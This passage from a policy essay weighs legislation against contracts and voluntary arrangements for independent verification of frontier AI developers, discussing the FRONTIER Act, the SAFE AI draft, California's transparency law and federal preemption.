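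The July FRONTIER Act would have supplied part of what is missing. A verification organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then have stopped the model. The organisation would still have worked for the company that hired it, as financial auditors do. To address this conflict of interest, the bill would have licensed the verifiers, banned material misrepresentations in their reports and had Congress's audit office check their independence every year. Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI draft, would not depend on a developer's fees, but the government would have to compete with developers to recruit them.

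A voluntary arrangement also covers only the companies that choose it. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors one of the most promising suggestions and argued that only legislation could require them at every company. The administration has tried to move faster, and Hashim and colleagues report that the president's AI task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. A company might satisfy that demand by hiring a friendly auditor for a narrow task. The July bill, by contrast, specified what a verifier had to assess and which records it could see.

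### Whether to legislate

A contract gives the government rights over one company for as long as both sides want to keep it. A statute can cover a developer that has never sold to the government, or one that has just lost its contract in a dispute over use rights. Anyone can read a statute, which answers much of Tillipman's objection to settling public questions in private agreements. A statute also survives a change of president more easily than an executive order does. The reporting duty that President Biden imposed on AI developers ended on his successor's first day, whereas repealing a law takes another act of Congress. A president who dislikes the law can still weaken it by appointing a passive regulator or leaving the regulator's office short of staff.

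But Congress is slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. According to LawAI, a research institute on AI law, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state laws, and Trahan joined only after Anthropic announced what its Mythos model could do in cybersecurity. Legislators can limit the harm from delay by giving officials emergency powers immediately and phasing in the rest, as the SAFE AI draft does. Agencies can also ask for inspection rights in their contracts while they wait.

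Laws about a fast-changing technology are hard to write. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal system, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, answers that Congress should license expert verifiers and let them update their methods instead of fixing technical standards in law.

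Licensing verifiers solves only part of the problem. The July bill required them to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits but might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. It passes if the chance of disaster is 1 percent, because the expected harm is $10 billion, but fails if the chance is 3 percent, which raises the expected harm to $30 billion. No current test can reliably tell those two probabilities apart, so verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Simpler duties, such as reporting a theft or letting an inspector in, do not depend on such estimates and could start sooner.

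Companies will try to shape any law, as Anthropic's draft and OpenAI's blueprint show. They also shape contracts, usually with fewer people watching, as when GSA removed the broad licence from its clause because industry objected. The greater danger with legislation is that one bad provision binds every agency. A law that made an emergency order harder to obtain and also barred the states from acting could leave the public with less protection than it has now.

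The last common objection is that strict rules will push AI work abroad. California offers some early evidence. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco. But publishing a framework is a small burden for them, so their staying does not show how they would react to a licence requirement or a limit on the pace of research. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, predicts that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

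*Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* (Arnold and Amdur, 2026) argues that Congress should act instead of the states, because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. A national law would also be harder to escape. A developer can leave California and keep its American customers, but it could not avoid a federal law by moving its laboratory if Congress tied the rules to sales in the United States, as the EU ties its own to the European market. A developer that moved abroad and kept its best model for internal use could evade the rules more easily, because American inspectors would have no right to enter a foreign laboratory without the host country's agreement.
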